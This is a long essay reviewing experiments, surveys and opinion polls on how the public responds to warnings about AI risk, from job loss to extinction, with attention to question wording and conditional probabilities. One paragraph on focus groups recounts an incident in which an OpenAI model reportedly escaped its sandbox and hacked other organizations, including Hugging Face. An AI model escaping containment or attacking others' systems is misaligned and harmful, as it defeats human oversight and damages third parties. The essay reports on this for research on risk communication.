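In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes cautiously concludes that talk about distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to current ones. The data support this for individual readers who see a handful of headlines in one survey, but provide much less evidence about the effects of years of coverage.

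Rating risks is also different from dividing limited attention among them. A participant can give every risk a nine, but newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time. Hoes and Gilardi asked for rankings in their first two experiments, which come closer to reflecting these limits, but their article's test of the objection relies on the ratings.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, reasonably treats the result as evidence that warnings don't distract individuals, and leaves open how warnings affect institutional agendas, research funding and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. Testing that would require comparing budgets, staffing and parliamentary time before and after a burst of warnings. The experiments therefore neither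 support nor rule out the House of Lords' worry about policymakers.

### Messages that people say would move them

Campaigners want to know whether a warning gets people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans about this on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent answered 15 questions, picking the best and worst of four randomly drawn messages each time. Each of the 18 messages therefore appeared about 3,500 times, enough for a fairly stable ranking.

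Messages about jobs had the highest average score, and messages about children also scored very well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle. Respondents tended to choose messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the worst of the four. Existential risk had the lowest score and ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth out of six.

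The method makes respondents choose between messages, so they can't rate all of them highly. But it has no control group and no group that saw only one theme, so a score shows only how a message compared with the other 17. Existential risk could have come last whether all 18 messages made people more willing to act or none did.

Three messages are a small sample of a theme. One of the three mental health messages, a story about an AI therapist that left the speaker unsure what was real, scored so badly that it pulled the theme's average below zero. Without it, the average would have been zero, meaning that respondents picked the other two messages as best and worst about equally often. The existential messages could have been similarly poor examples of their theme. The scale of a harm also can't fully explain a low score, because messages about weapons of mass destruction, which threaten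 mass death too, did particularly well among Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

It is not entirely clear what respondents were choosing. Trippenbach and colleagues introduce the survey as a search for the messages most likely to make people sign a petition or contact a representative, but they later describe respondents choosing the most "compelling" message and call some themes the "least persuasive". People can find a message compelling without acting on it, and the survey did not offer them anything to sign. The researchers' focus groups also raise doubts about whether the winning theme, jobs, would lead to political action, because participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, often thinking it was up to them to retrain.

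The researchers are open about their interest in the outcome. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they argue that the public must be mobilized if governments are to regulate AI. They take the extinction risk seriously and write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they had no obvious motive to make existential risk look weak. Their interest matters more for what they chose to measure. They wanted to know what a campaign should lead with, so they tested messages against each other, which doesn't measure what people believe.

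Before reporting the test, Trippenbach and colleagues offered an explanation based on people's tendency to avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle with dangers unlike anything in their lives. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers concede that they have no direct experimental evidence of these mechanisms operating in the case of AI. The low score isn't such evidence, because a dull or hopeless message would also have scored low.

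A British trial found a similar result for extinction but a different one for jobs. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the research group Social Change Lab ran a randomized trial with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. Participants read about an AI harm, and the researchers then measured their willingness to act. Environmental harms scored 100 on the resulting index, jobs 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. A score of 14 doesn't mean that 14 per cent of people would act.

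Jobs may have come first in the American test partly because that test had no environmental theme. The British trial also had a better measure of action, a real petition for AI regulation, which over a quarter of all participants signed. That figure combines all the groups, so readers can't tell whether people who read about extinction signed less often. Social Change Lab shares the aims of AI safety campaigners, and in its funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk experimental message testing*, it promised evidence they could use immediately.

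### Whether a less mobilizing message is less believed

In the American test, Trippenbach and colleagues did not ask whether respondents believed the messages, so its rankings don't show that people think extinction by AI is nonsense. Someone may believe a warning of extinction and still pick a different message because they feel powerless, or because they can imagine writing to a representative about their child's chatbot but not about the end of the world.

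Other evidence suggests that disbelief also plays a part. In Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment, people rated existential outcomes less likely than immediate harms. But Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examined why people rejected the 2023 statement that called extinction from AI a global priority. The most common reason concerned salience rather than belief, with 36 per cent saying that other things mattered more, often naming climate change.

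Extinction warnings are therefore probably less believed than warnings about jobs and less likely to move people to act. It is unknown how much of the difference in action comes from the difference in belief. Researchers could find out by showing each participant one warning, asking how likely the harm is, and then offering a petition to sign.

### Longer texts about benefits, risks and bias

Readers may respond more to a whole article than to a headline or one-line message. An experiment published in *Science Communication* in 2025 surveyed 3,165 Americans in May 2024. Everyone read a one-sentence definition of AI. One group then read a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits for health care, work, safety and education. Another read one of similar length about risks in the same areas, including serious errors, more surveillance and pupils who never learn to write. The control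 group read only the definition.

On seven-point scales, the article about risks lowered people's expectations of AI's effects by 0.80 points, while the article about benefits raised them by 0.40. The risk article reduced support for developing AI by 0.67 points, and the benefit article increased it by 0.24. The effects on views of regulation were smaller. Readers of the risk article rated federal regulation 0.21 points more important than the control group did, and the benefit article made no detectable difference.

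Readers of the risk article also agreed 0.31 points more strongly that scientists should understand all the problems before releasing more AI applications. Their confidence that science can overcome almost any problem fell by 0.22 points. Someone who relies on the authority of science to warn about AI may therefore slightly weaken that authority.

These effects are larger than that of a single sentence. In a 2021 experiment by Bingaman and colleagues, 55 per cent of people told that AI "could spell the end of humanity" supported its development, against 58 per cent of those who read no such message. But the newer articles listed many everyday harms and benefits, so nobody can tell which items caused the effects or what effect an article about extinction would have had. The researchers also removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article to skim,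 so the groups may have differed in patience as well as in what they read.

The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes experiments with 7,867 American adults, run in three waves between July 2022 and March 2023. The evidence is therefore older than the publication date suggests, and many participants had probably never used a chatbot. Participants read a short text for at least 30 seconds before answering questions, except in the control group, which went straight to the questions.

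All the texts were about AI and bias. In the first wave, some only defined AI as a process for finding patterns in data, while others added that it amplifies bias in society or pastes shreds of data back together into a distorted picture. The second wave's texts appealed to fairness, rights, justice or the government's responsibility, or described a better future. The third wave's texts described everyday uses of AI, such as spam filters and fraud alerts, and some also included a passage about bias. The Institute measured beliefs about bias, support for specific policies, confidence that society could do something about the problem, and whether people thought AI could reason, feel or become conscious.

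This work can help explain algorithmic discrimination, but it doesn't show how the head of a laboratory should word a warning of catastrophe, and some of its aims could work against such a warning. A pilot survey with 250 people looked for definitions that would make them less inclined to see AI as sentient. People who think of AI as pattern-finding software may find it harder to believe a warning about losing control of it, though nobody has tested this.

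### Who gives the warning

Listeners may discount a company head because the company profits from attention, an academic because they have never built an advanced AI system, and a former employee because they may bear a grudge. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have given people the same warning of catastrophe under different speakers' names, and no one seems to have told only some participants that the speaker had a financial interest. Researchers have therefore not run the most direct test available of the common charge that warnings are a form of marketing, though it would be inexpensive.

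A related 2025 experiment with 2,142 Americans attributed messages about AI's environmental impact to either a scientist or a journalist. Neither has much to gain from what they say about AI's energy use, so even a clear difference between them would not settle the question about company heads. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which messages about agreement among scientists raised support for AI. This hints that a warning from many scientists might be more effective than a warning from one, but the experiments concerned approval of beneficial uses.

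The most direct evidence on warnings from company heads comes from focus groups. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes sessions in July and August 2026 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who used a dial to record their reactions as they heard a script. The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of them. Liberals found this argument fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

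For August, Engagious replaced the three men with an account of a recent incident. An OpenAI model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and hacked others, including the AI company Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the account had a sizable persuasive effect and that the future risks no longer seemed like implausible fearmongering.

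Engagious did not assign people to scripts at random, and it changed other things between the rounds, so the result does not establish that events persuade people where executives' warnings fail. In the August script, Engagious acknowledged that the risks sound like science fiction and replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanizing. The result is still a good reason to run a randomized version, with the same risk supported by an executive's warning in one script and by an incident in the other.

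A story may not need to describe a real event to be compelling. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes an experiment with several stories about AI harms. Most came from news reports, but the most compelling was a hypothetical story about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. Perhaps the Hugging Face story worked because it was concrete, not because it was true. But Trippenbach and colleagues found that vivid storytelling did worse than plain statements about risks to jobs and children.

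Engagious' participants supported six proposed policies, including government testing of AI systems and a "kill switch" for emergencies, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that pattern holds more widely, a speaker who fails to convince people of the danger may lose less political support than expected. Conservatives preferred these specific measures to the general idea of "more regulation".

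### Experiments on the condition itself

None of the experiments on headlines, short messages or mock articles compared a warning that states its condition with the same warning without the condition. Hoes and Gilardi varied the kind of risk, Trippenbach and colleagues varied the theme and the style of appeal, and the experiment in *Science Communication* varied whether the news was good or bad. None of them asked participants what the text had claimed. Hoes and Gilardi list 19 outcomes across their three experiments but did not measure comprehension.

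This limits how one can interpret even their clearest result. A participant who rated AI as more capable of causing catastrophe after seeing five alarming headlines may have been persuaded by a conditional warning or may have taken it as a prediction, since the wording "will cause or be capable of causing" covers both. A low rating could come from someone who dismissed the headlines as fantasy or from someone who understood them and expects governments to step in. These experiments can't show how often people take a conditional warning as a prediction.

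The FrameWorks Institute's texts are a partial exception, since some contain a real conditional, that if the data given to an algorithm are biased, its results will be too. A reader could take this as a claim that the data are biased and so are the results. The questions that followed were about AI in general, such as whether its results are always accurate, and a reader with either interpretation could disagree with that. However, the Institute wrote some texts in pairs that differ mainly by one clause, about whether AI has awareness. The same method would work for the clause "if companies go on unimpeded".

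*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a talk Soares gave at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin and Soares asked for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, assuming that companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". Of about 180 people present, 89 answered both before and after the talk. Their median answer rose from the 40–60 per cent band to the 60–80 per cent band, and the mean rose from about 50 to 57 per cent.

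Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates the most. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, while among ten self-described experts, two lowered theirs and none raised it. The survey is weak evidence that such talks persuade the general public, because it had no control group, the audience had chosen to attend, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him.

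Kestin and Soares took their question from a 2023 survey of AI researchers and added the assumption that companies would be unimpeded. Without that assumption, 1,321 researchers had given a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16 per cent. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that adding it may have raised their audience's answers. It should have if people understood it, because it rules out intervention. But the audience also differed from the researchers in many other ways, answered in bands instead of exact figures, and had seen more than two further years of AI progress. Including the assumption for a random half of one sample would separate its effect from these differences.

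## Studies of stated dates and probabilities

In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether nearer dates make warnings seem more urgent, using forecasts about jobs and a sample of 2,440 American adults. If people care more about dangers that feel close, moving a forecast from 2060 to 2026 should worry them more and increase their support for policies that would protect them.

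### Job losses in 2026, 2030 or 2060

Menon and Zhang randomly divided participants into four groups. Three groups read that transformative AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and that experts thought it could replace workers from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. The control group read no date. Participants then estimated when machines would take over their own job and other people's, rated how much they worried about job loss, and gave their views on several policies.

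The University of California, Merced, where Menon works, has published two accounts of the results. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reproduces the abstract from the *Journal of Politics*, while UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) is a press release. Together they give these findings:

| Outcome | Effect of an earlier date | Effect of reading any date |
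|---|---|---|
| Worry about job loss | No general increase | Modest increase |
| Expected date of job loss | No meaningful change | Somewhat sooner |
| Support for a universal basic income | None detected | None detected |
| Support for limits on automation | None detected | None detected |
| Support for funding job retraining | None detected | None detected |

The press release first says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, but the abstract says that they generally did not. The release later supports the abstract, reporting that only the 2060 forecast raised worry significantly and that people who read that AI was imminent were not significantly more worried than those given a distant date. The discrepancy probably comes from confusing the effect of an early date with the effect of reading any forecast. Neither account gives the size of the effects.

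The 2060 group differed significantly from the control group and the 2026 group did not, but the 2060 and 2026 groups could still have been close to each other. The results therefore do not show that distant dates worry people more. With about 610 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation (the typical spread of people's answers).

Still, it is surprising that 2060 did as well as 2026, since many working adults will have retired by then. The researchers suggest that participants found the later forecast more credible. If so, an early date may make the threat more pressing but also harder to believe, and the two effects may cancel out. Menon and Zhang did not test how credible people found the forecasts, so they can't tell whether this happened or people were simply indifferent to dates. Someone writing a warning can explain the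 reasons for an early date that sounds incredible, but explanations won't help if the audience doesn't care about dates.

Early dates conflict with what most people expect. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked when an AI model would succeed 80 per cent of the time at software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. The median answer was 2030 among AI experts, 2028 among superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) and 2037 among the public. But Menon and Zhang's participants answered two years earlier, when AI was far less capable, so people may find a near date easier to believe now.

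### Political speeches about automation

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment that tested undated warnings about jobs and also looked at political action. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Three groups each read a short speech by an invented politician, and a control group read nothing.

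The pessimistic speech said flatly that automation and AI "will lead to a worse future", with fewer jobs and lower wages, and promised to protect workers. The optimistic speech predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote the technology. The balanced speech called the impact uncertain, said that the changes would "potentially" lead to job loss, and promised both kinds of policy. The table gives each speech's effect in percentage points, compared with the control group:

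| Outcome | Pessimistic | Balanced | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants politicians to intervene | +6.7 | +4.0 | −2.6 |
| Mentions job losses when giving reasons | +12.1 | +5.5 | −2.9 |
| Willing to sign a petition | +0.8 (not significant) | −3.5 | −3.0 |

The pessimistic speech increased demand for intervention, which was already 64 per cent in the control group. The increase was 10.8 points in Italy, 6.3 in the United States and 2.7 in Germany, where it could be due to chance. The pessimistic speech, which made a flat prediction, also had a larger effect than the balanced speech, which hedged its prediction with "potentially". But the balanced speech also described benefits and promised to promote AI, so the comparison doesn't show that the hedge weakened the message.

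All three speeches, including the optimistic one, slightly increased support for specific policies such as constraints on big technology companies, redistribution and education, so the warning can't explain the increase. The control group didn't read a speech or answer questions about one, and perhaps doing so made people more interested in policy. The exception was a tax on robots, which had more support after the pessimistic speech than after the optimistic one. Overall, the results fit Menon and Zhang's in suggesting that a warning about jobs can persuade people that politicians should do something without making them much more supportive of a particular remedy.

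Battiston and colleagues also offered participants three petitions on Change.org, one to match each speech. Almost 43 per cent said they would sign one, but only about 3 per cent did. The survey company would not allow the link to appear before the final screen, which may have reduced the number of signatures. Of the 320 people who signed, 52 per cent chose the balanced petition, 36 per cent the pessimistic one and 12 per cent the optimistic one. The researchers could not match signatures to speeches, so the effects in the table concern only what people said they would do.

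According to the paper's subtitle, politicizing AI "reduces mobilization potential". The optimistic and balanced speeches did make people less willing to sign, but the pessimistic speech, which most resembles a warning, left people about as willing as before.

None of the effects on policy views seems to have lasted. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they found no differences between the groups. With about 750 people in each group, the margin of error on a difference would be roughly 5 points, so they would probably have detected a full 6.7-point effect but might have missed one half that size. The speeches also made no significant difference to how likely people thought they were to lose their own jobs. Participants may have accepted the warning as a description of the economy without applying it to themselves.

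### Probabilities that depend on a condition

No one appears to have published an experiment in which randomly chosen readers see different probabilities of an AI catastrophe, such as 1, 10 or 50 per cent. Most of the evidence on probabilities concerns the estimates people give when asked, and these depend partly on what the question tells them to assume.

Before hearing Soares speak, the Harvard audience described in the previous section gave a median probability of about 50 per cent for extinction or severe disempowerment, assuming that companies would go on largely unimpeded. This was ten times what AI researchers had given in 2023 without that assumption. A short calculation shows how much of the gap the assumption could explain.

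If a researcher puts the overall probability at 5 per cent and the chance that companies will go on unimpeded at 50 per cent, the probability given that condition is at most 10 per cent (0.05 ÷ 0.5), and it is that high only if all the danger lies in that case. For it to reach 50 per cent, the researcher would have to put the chance that companies go on unimpeded at 10 per cent or less. The added assumption should raise the answer, perhaps by a lot, but it could explain a tenfold gap only if researchers were nearly certain that somebody would intervene.

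Self-selection probably explains more. Before the talk, 93 per cent of the matched Harvard participants agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Kestin and Soares compare this with 70 per cent of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey.

The researchers' figure of 5 per cent also has problems. It comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey by Grace, Stewart and colleagues of 2,778 people who had published AI research. Each respondent answered one of three versions of the question. The first asked about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment caused by "future AI advances", the second added a limit of 100 years, and the third gave the cause as people's inability to control advanced AI systems. Depending on the version, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents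 gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

Researchers who took part may also have differed from those who did not. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought the questions promoted the idea of an existential threat. Roughly 14 per cent of the 20,000 or so people invited responded. If sceptics were more likely to decline, the published figures are too high.

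*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), another survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned. Learning about the arguments may make experts worry, or experts who are already worried may be more likely to learn about them.

Grace's team repeated its survey in 2024. In October 2025, AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published by the group that runs the survey, still described the results as "coming soon". A different survey now provides something more useful for judging conditional warnings. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the institute asked a panel in May and June 2026 about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, in which more than 10 per cent of people die within five years. Panel members answered once on the assumption that AI progress up to 2030 is slow and once on the assumption that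 it is rapid. In the slow scenario AI is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert answers were:

| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.92 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 4 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 8 |

These answers give both conditional probabilities that most public warnings leave out. They suggest that experts see rapid progress as about five times as dangerous as slow progress over the century, but don't think slow progress is safe. The last column doesn't estimate the effect of a treaty, since progress might be slow only because the technology turns out to be difficult.

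The figures also do not show that experts have become more worried since 2023, because they cover different outcomes. The institute asked about mass death, which could fall well short of extinction, and excluded a loss of human control that kills few people. The 5 per cent figure from 2023 includes such a loss of control.

The panel's median expert also gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. One such restriction would hardly stop AI development, so these experts seem far from the near-certainty about government intervention that the Harvard comparison would require.

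The public sometimes gives lower probabilities than experts do. The median member of the public gave a 35 per cent chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with 62 per cent for experts and 70 per cent for superforecasters. At least for harms on this scale, an expert's honest estimate will often be higher than the audience expects.

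### Estimates before and after a warning

The Harvard audience's median estimate rose from 50 to 70 per cent, which overstates the change, as the mean rose by about 6 points. The median could move only in large steps because participants chose between seven ranges and the researchers counted each answer as the midpoint of its range. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 left it unchanged.

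Newcomers changed their estimates most, as the previous section described, and no self-described expert raised theirs. Between these groups, 39 per cent of those with moderate familiarity raised their estimate, as did 22 per cent of those who had heard a great deal. Familiarity was not significantly related to people's estimates before the talk, but afterwards less familiar people tended to give higher ones. They may have been hearing good arguments for the first time, or been less able to spot weak ones.

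Confidence also rose, most of all among people who had heard only a little, and people who changed their estimates tended to become more confident. Kestin and Soares take this as evidence that participants had really changed their minds. But a persuasive one-hour session could produce the same pattern even if its effect wore off by the next morning, and no later survey checked whether the change lasted. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If people who were unimpressed were more likely to leave early or ignore the second survey, the reported rise is too large.

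Soares co-wrote the book, spoke at the event and co-wrote the study, so he had an interest in the result. The anonymous poll should have reduced the pressure on participants to please him. He and Kestin also published the unflattering result for experts and discussed most of these limitations, which makes the study easier to trust.

Like the Harvard study, an older study of news coverage had no comparison group. In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, an organization that tries to raise awareness of such risks, surveyed seven groups of 50 Americans before and after each group read or watched one item about AI and extinction. The mean estimated probability of extinction rose in every group:

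- by 11 points after an article by Yudkowsky in *Time*
- by about 9 points after items from CNN and CNBC
- by about 8 points after items from *The Economist* and a Fox News video
- by about 4 points after a second *Time* article, by Barten and Yampolskiy, and a Fox News article

Concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The Observatory suggests that items from trusted outlets have more effect, since participants trusted Fox News least and its items raised concern least. However, the two *Time* articles were at opposite ends of the list, so trust in the outlet can't fully explain the results. The items also differed in length, format and argument. Differences of a few points mean little with groups of this size, because five people who each raise their estimate by 40 points will raise the average of 50 people by 4 points.

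A small survey by AI Impacts, *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?*, shows why a comparison group matters. Americans were asked how likely very advanced AI is to cause extinction or substantial disempowerment if humanity develops it. Each person then read one of eleven texts and answered again. Ten of the texts argued that AI is dangerous. The eleventh claimed to do so too, but argued only that AI might contribute substantially to making music.

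In the main round, 20 per cent of people raised their estimate and 15 per cent lowered it. The arguments about danger raised the average by only about 1.3 points. The text about music was less effective at raising estimates than most of the real arguments but more effective than two of them, and participants found it more compelling than most of the other texts. AI Impacts calls the survey "small and scrappy", and each text had only about 45 readers. Even so, many people clearly change their answer when asked twice, whatever they have read in between.

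But random changes should go up about as often as down. At Harvard, nearly five times as many people raised their answers as lowered them, and the average rose in all seven of the Observatory's groups. Those answers rose either because of the arguments themselves or because people felt that the researchers expected a higher number the second time.

AI Impacts also found that counterarguments could reverse the effect. In an early round, each argument came with a list of objections, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. Estimates rose overall once AI Impacts removed the objections. At Harvard, Kestin also put objections to Soares, but estimates still rose, perhaps because Soares could answer them. One reader of the AI Impacts survey suggested testing this by printing a reply under each objection.

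### Numbers that may pull answers towards them

An appeal to expert opinion was the least effective text in the AI Impacts survey at raising people's estimates. This is discouraging for campaigners, who often use that argument in public. Another reader pointed out a possible reason. The text said that experts put substantial credence on human extinction and gave 5 per cent as an example, but participants across the survey had given a median of 11 per cent and an average of 24 per cent before reading anything. Many of them had therefore started above the experts' figure and may have adjusted towards it.

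If that explanation is right, a scientist who warns of a 5 per cent risk could reassure part of the audience, whereas Jurkovic's "coin toss" would alarm nearly everyone who believed it. The explanation also fits the laboratory finding that people think of a 5 to 10 per cent risk as low. But so few people read the text that it could have come last by chance, and participants' distrust of experts could also explain the result.

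The answer options in a survey can have a similar influence. AI Impacts had some people type a probability, others move a slider, and others choose from ranges that included "less than 1 per cent" and "1 to 5 per cent". The last group gave substantially lower estimates before reading any argument, possibly because seeing such small numbers made small answers seem acceptable. In the Harvard survey, the lowest range was "under 5 per cent", labelled as very unlikely or impossible, and five of the seven ranges were above 20 per cent. The researchers surveyed in 2023 typed their own numbers. Some of the gap between the Harvard respondents and the researchers may therefore come from the difference in answer format.

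## What opinion polls show and what their wording hides

The share of Americans who seem worried that AI could end humanity ranges from about a quarter to about three quarters, depending on the poll. Much of that range comes from differences in the questions. Pollsters may ask how likely extinction is, how concerned people are about it, whether the government should prioritize controlling AI, or whether AI is among the issues that matter most to them. A person can answer each of these differently without being inconsistent.

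Yahoo and YouGov asked about likelihood in October 2025. The magazine The Argument also asked about likelihood, as well as voters' top issues, in the poll reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). The sources on concern are YouGov's question-by-question tables (2026) and Quinnipiac University Poll's release *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a poll about the size of the risk, run by the firm Public First for *Politico*. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a poll on government priorities by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. In the table, quotation marks show original wording, and the rest is paraphrase.

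| Poll | Dates and sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov | October 2025 | Is AI likely to destroy humanity? | 53% likely |
| YouGov | 31 March–2 April 2026; 1,099 adult citizens | How much does "the possibility" that AI "will cause the end of the human race" concern you? | 18% very, 27% somewhat |
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June 2026; 3,008 registered voters | Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely |
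| The Argument | As above | What are your top two issues? | 6% included AI |
| Public First for *Politico* | 13–15 September 2026; 2,064 adults | How great is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | 17% "almost certain", 20% "significant", 26% moderate |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September 2026; 2,140 adults | How important is it that the government keeps AI under human control? | About 80% "extremely" or "very" important |
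| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September 2026; adults | How concerned are you that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival"? | 38% very, 35% somewhat |

The margins of error, where the table's sources give them, are about 2 to 4 points. They account only for chance in who takes part, not for the effect of wording, which can be several times larger.

### How likely people think extinction is

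Yahoo/YouGov's figure was 53 per cent, and The Argument's was 27 per cent seven months later, despite rapid AI progress in the meantime. This difference doesn't show that belief fell, because "destroying humanity" can cover outcomes short of extinction, such as the collapse of civilization, and The Argument questioned only registered voters. Answer options also affect the figures, since a scale that includes "somewhat likely" will attract people who wouldn't call the outcome "likely" without qualification.

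In mid-September 2026, many news reports gave another figure, 63 per cent. It is the sum of the three answers from Public First's poll in the table: 17, 20 and 26 per cent. The largest group, the 26 per cent, chose the mildest of the three descriptions, a "moderate" risk. Yet *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (Common Dreams, 2026) reported the answers as fear, and *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported them as terror. Public First had asked people to judge a risk, and someone can judge a risk to be moderate without feeling afraid. Without the "moderate" answers, the total is 37 per cent, so both headlines depend on those answers for their majority.

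It is also unclear what probability people mean by a "moderate" risk. If most people take a "low risk" to mean 5 to 10 per cent and a "high risk" 40 to 50 per cent, as in the research that Teigen reviewed, "moderate" presumably lies between. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 20 per cent could then tell Public First that the risk was moderate and The Argument that extinction was unlikely. That would explain how one poll can find a majority and another only a quarter.

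The 17 per cent who answered "almost certain" are hard to interpret for another reason. Landymore describes them as fatalistic, but if the question was whether AI *could* destroy humanity, some may have meant that AI will almost certainly become powerful enough to do so, while still expecting people to prevent that destruction.

By coincidence, two polls on other questions also found 63 per cent. In December 2025, 63 per cent of voters told Fox News that they were extremely or very worried about AI, without reference to extinction. In September 2025, 63 per cent of 2,000 adults agreed that AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous" in the next few years, according to Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025). The advocacy group's examples were weapons and the blackmail of users. The three matching figures are not evidence of stable opinion,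 because each poll asked a different question.

### Concern about a possibility

People can answer YouGov's question on the end of the human race in at least two ways. They may say how worried they are given how probable they think it is, or how terrible it would be if it happened. Someone can also report less concern than another respondent while thinking the outcome more likely. One respondent might put the chance at 1 per cent but be "very concerned" because everyone would die, while another might put it at 40 per cent but be "not very concerned" because she expects it long after her own death.

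Some people may choose "very concerned" simply to show that they take human extinction seriously, which would inflate the figure. But the rest of the survey shows that people don't answer by severity alone. YouGov also asked about 15 other possible results of AI, showing each respondent a random ten. The shares who were very concerned included:

- 63 per cent for misleading deepfakes
- 57 per cent for a decline of human oversight in decision-making
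- 45 per cent for the replacement of human jobs
- 44 per cent for the creation of harmful weapons

Only 18 per cent were very concerned about the end of the human race, although it would be worse than any of the other harms. The other respondents must have discounted it, probably because it seemed unlikely or far off, but the question cannot separate these reasons. Hoes and Gilardi come closer to doing so by asking one question about likelihood and another about impact.

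Naming AI may also affect the answers. Between 18 February and 1 March 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 adult citizens about the end of the human race through "a technology", without specifying AI. It found 41 per cent concerned, compared with 45 per cent for AI a month later. The broader question should attract more concern, because it covers nuclear weapons as well as AI. When YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 people in August 2025 to choose up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction, 55 per cent chose nuclear war. The four-point difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign of the extra concern expected. Perhaps people asked about technology in general don't think of nuclear weapons.

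Quinnipiac's 73 per cent is 28 points above YouGov's 45 per cent, although both asked about concern. Part of the gap comes from the answer options. YouGov offered "not sure", which 18 per cent chose, while only 2 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion. Leaving these people out narrows the gap to about 20 points.

Quinnipiac's wording is also easier to agree with. A system that "could potentially threaten" human survival need not end it, and "could" and "potentially" both soften the claim, whereas YouGov asked about the possibility that AI "will cause" the end of the human race. The polls were also about six months apart, so nobody can tell from these two figures how much of the remaining gap comes from wording and how much from changes in opinion.

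### The missing condition

None of these questions about extinction includes a condition, so respondents have to guess whether companies will go on unimpeded or governments will intervene. Extinction may seem unlikely both to someone who thinks unrestrained development would probably be fatal but trusts governments to restrain it, and to someone who expects no restraint but thinks the technology is much less dangerous.

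This also makes trends in polls harder to interpret, because the overall probability of catastrophe falls when a warning's condition becomes less likely. If the United States and China signed a treaty, fewer people might tell a pollster that extinction was likely. A commentator could then report that the public had stopped believing the warnings, when people had simply taken the treaty into account.

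Pollsters have practical reasons to leave conditions out. Short questions are easier to answer, and a long-running series such as YouGov's is useful only if the wording stays the same. Including a condition would also require at least two questions, one about unimpeded development and one about a slowdown. The survey of the Harvard audience was unusual in stating its assumption, but it covered only one of the two cases.

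A long briefing can supply some of what a short question leaves out. In an August 2025 questionnaire, the Program for Public Consultation (2025) told respondents that some experts worry about the creation of highly intelligent and autonomous AI programs, which "could become uncontrollable by humans" and cause massive harm. It then introduced experts who disagree. The harm in this briefing clearly depends on somebody building such programs. People who have read both sides should better understand what they are judging, but this may also make their answers differ from those of people who have seen only headlines.

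### Distrust of AI leaders and belief in their warnings

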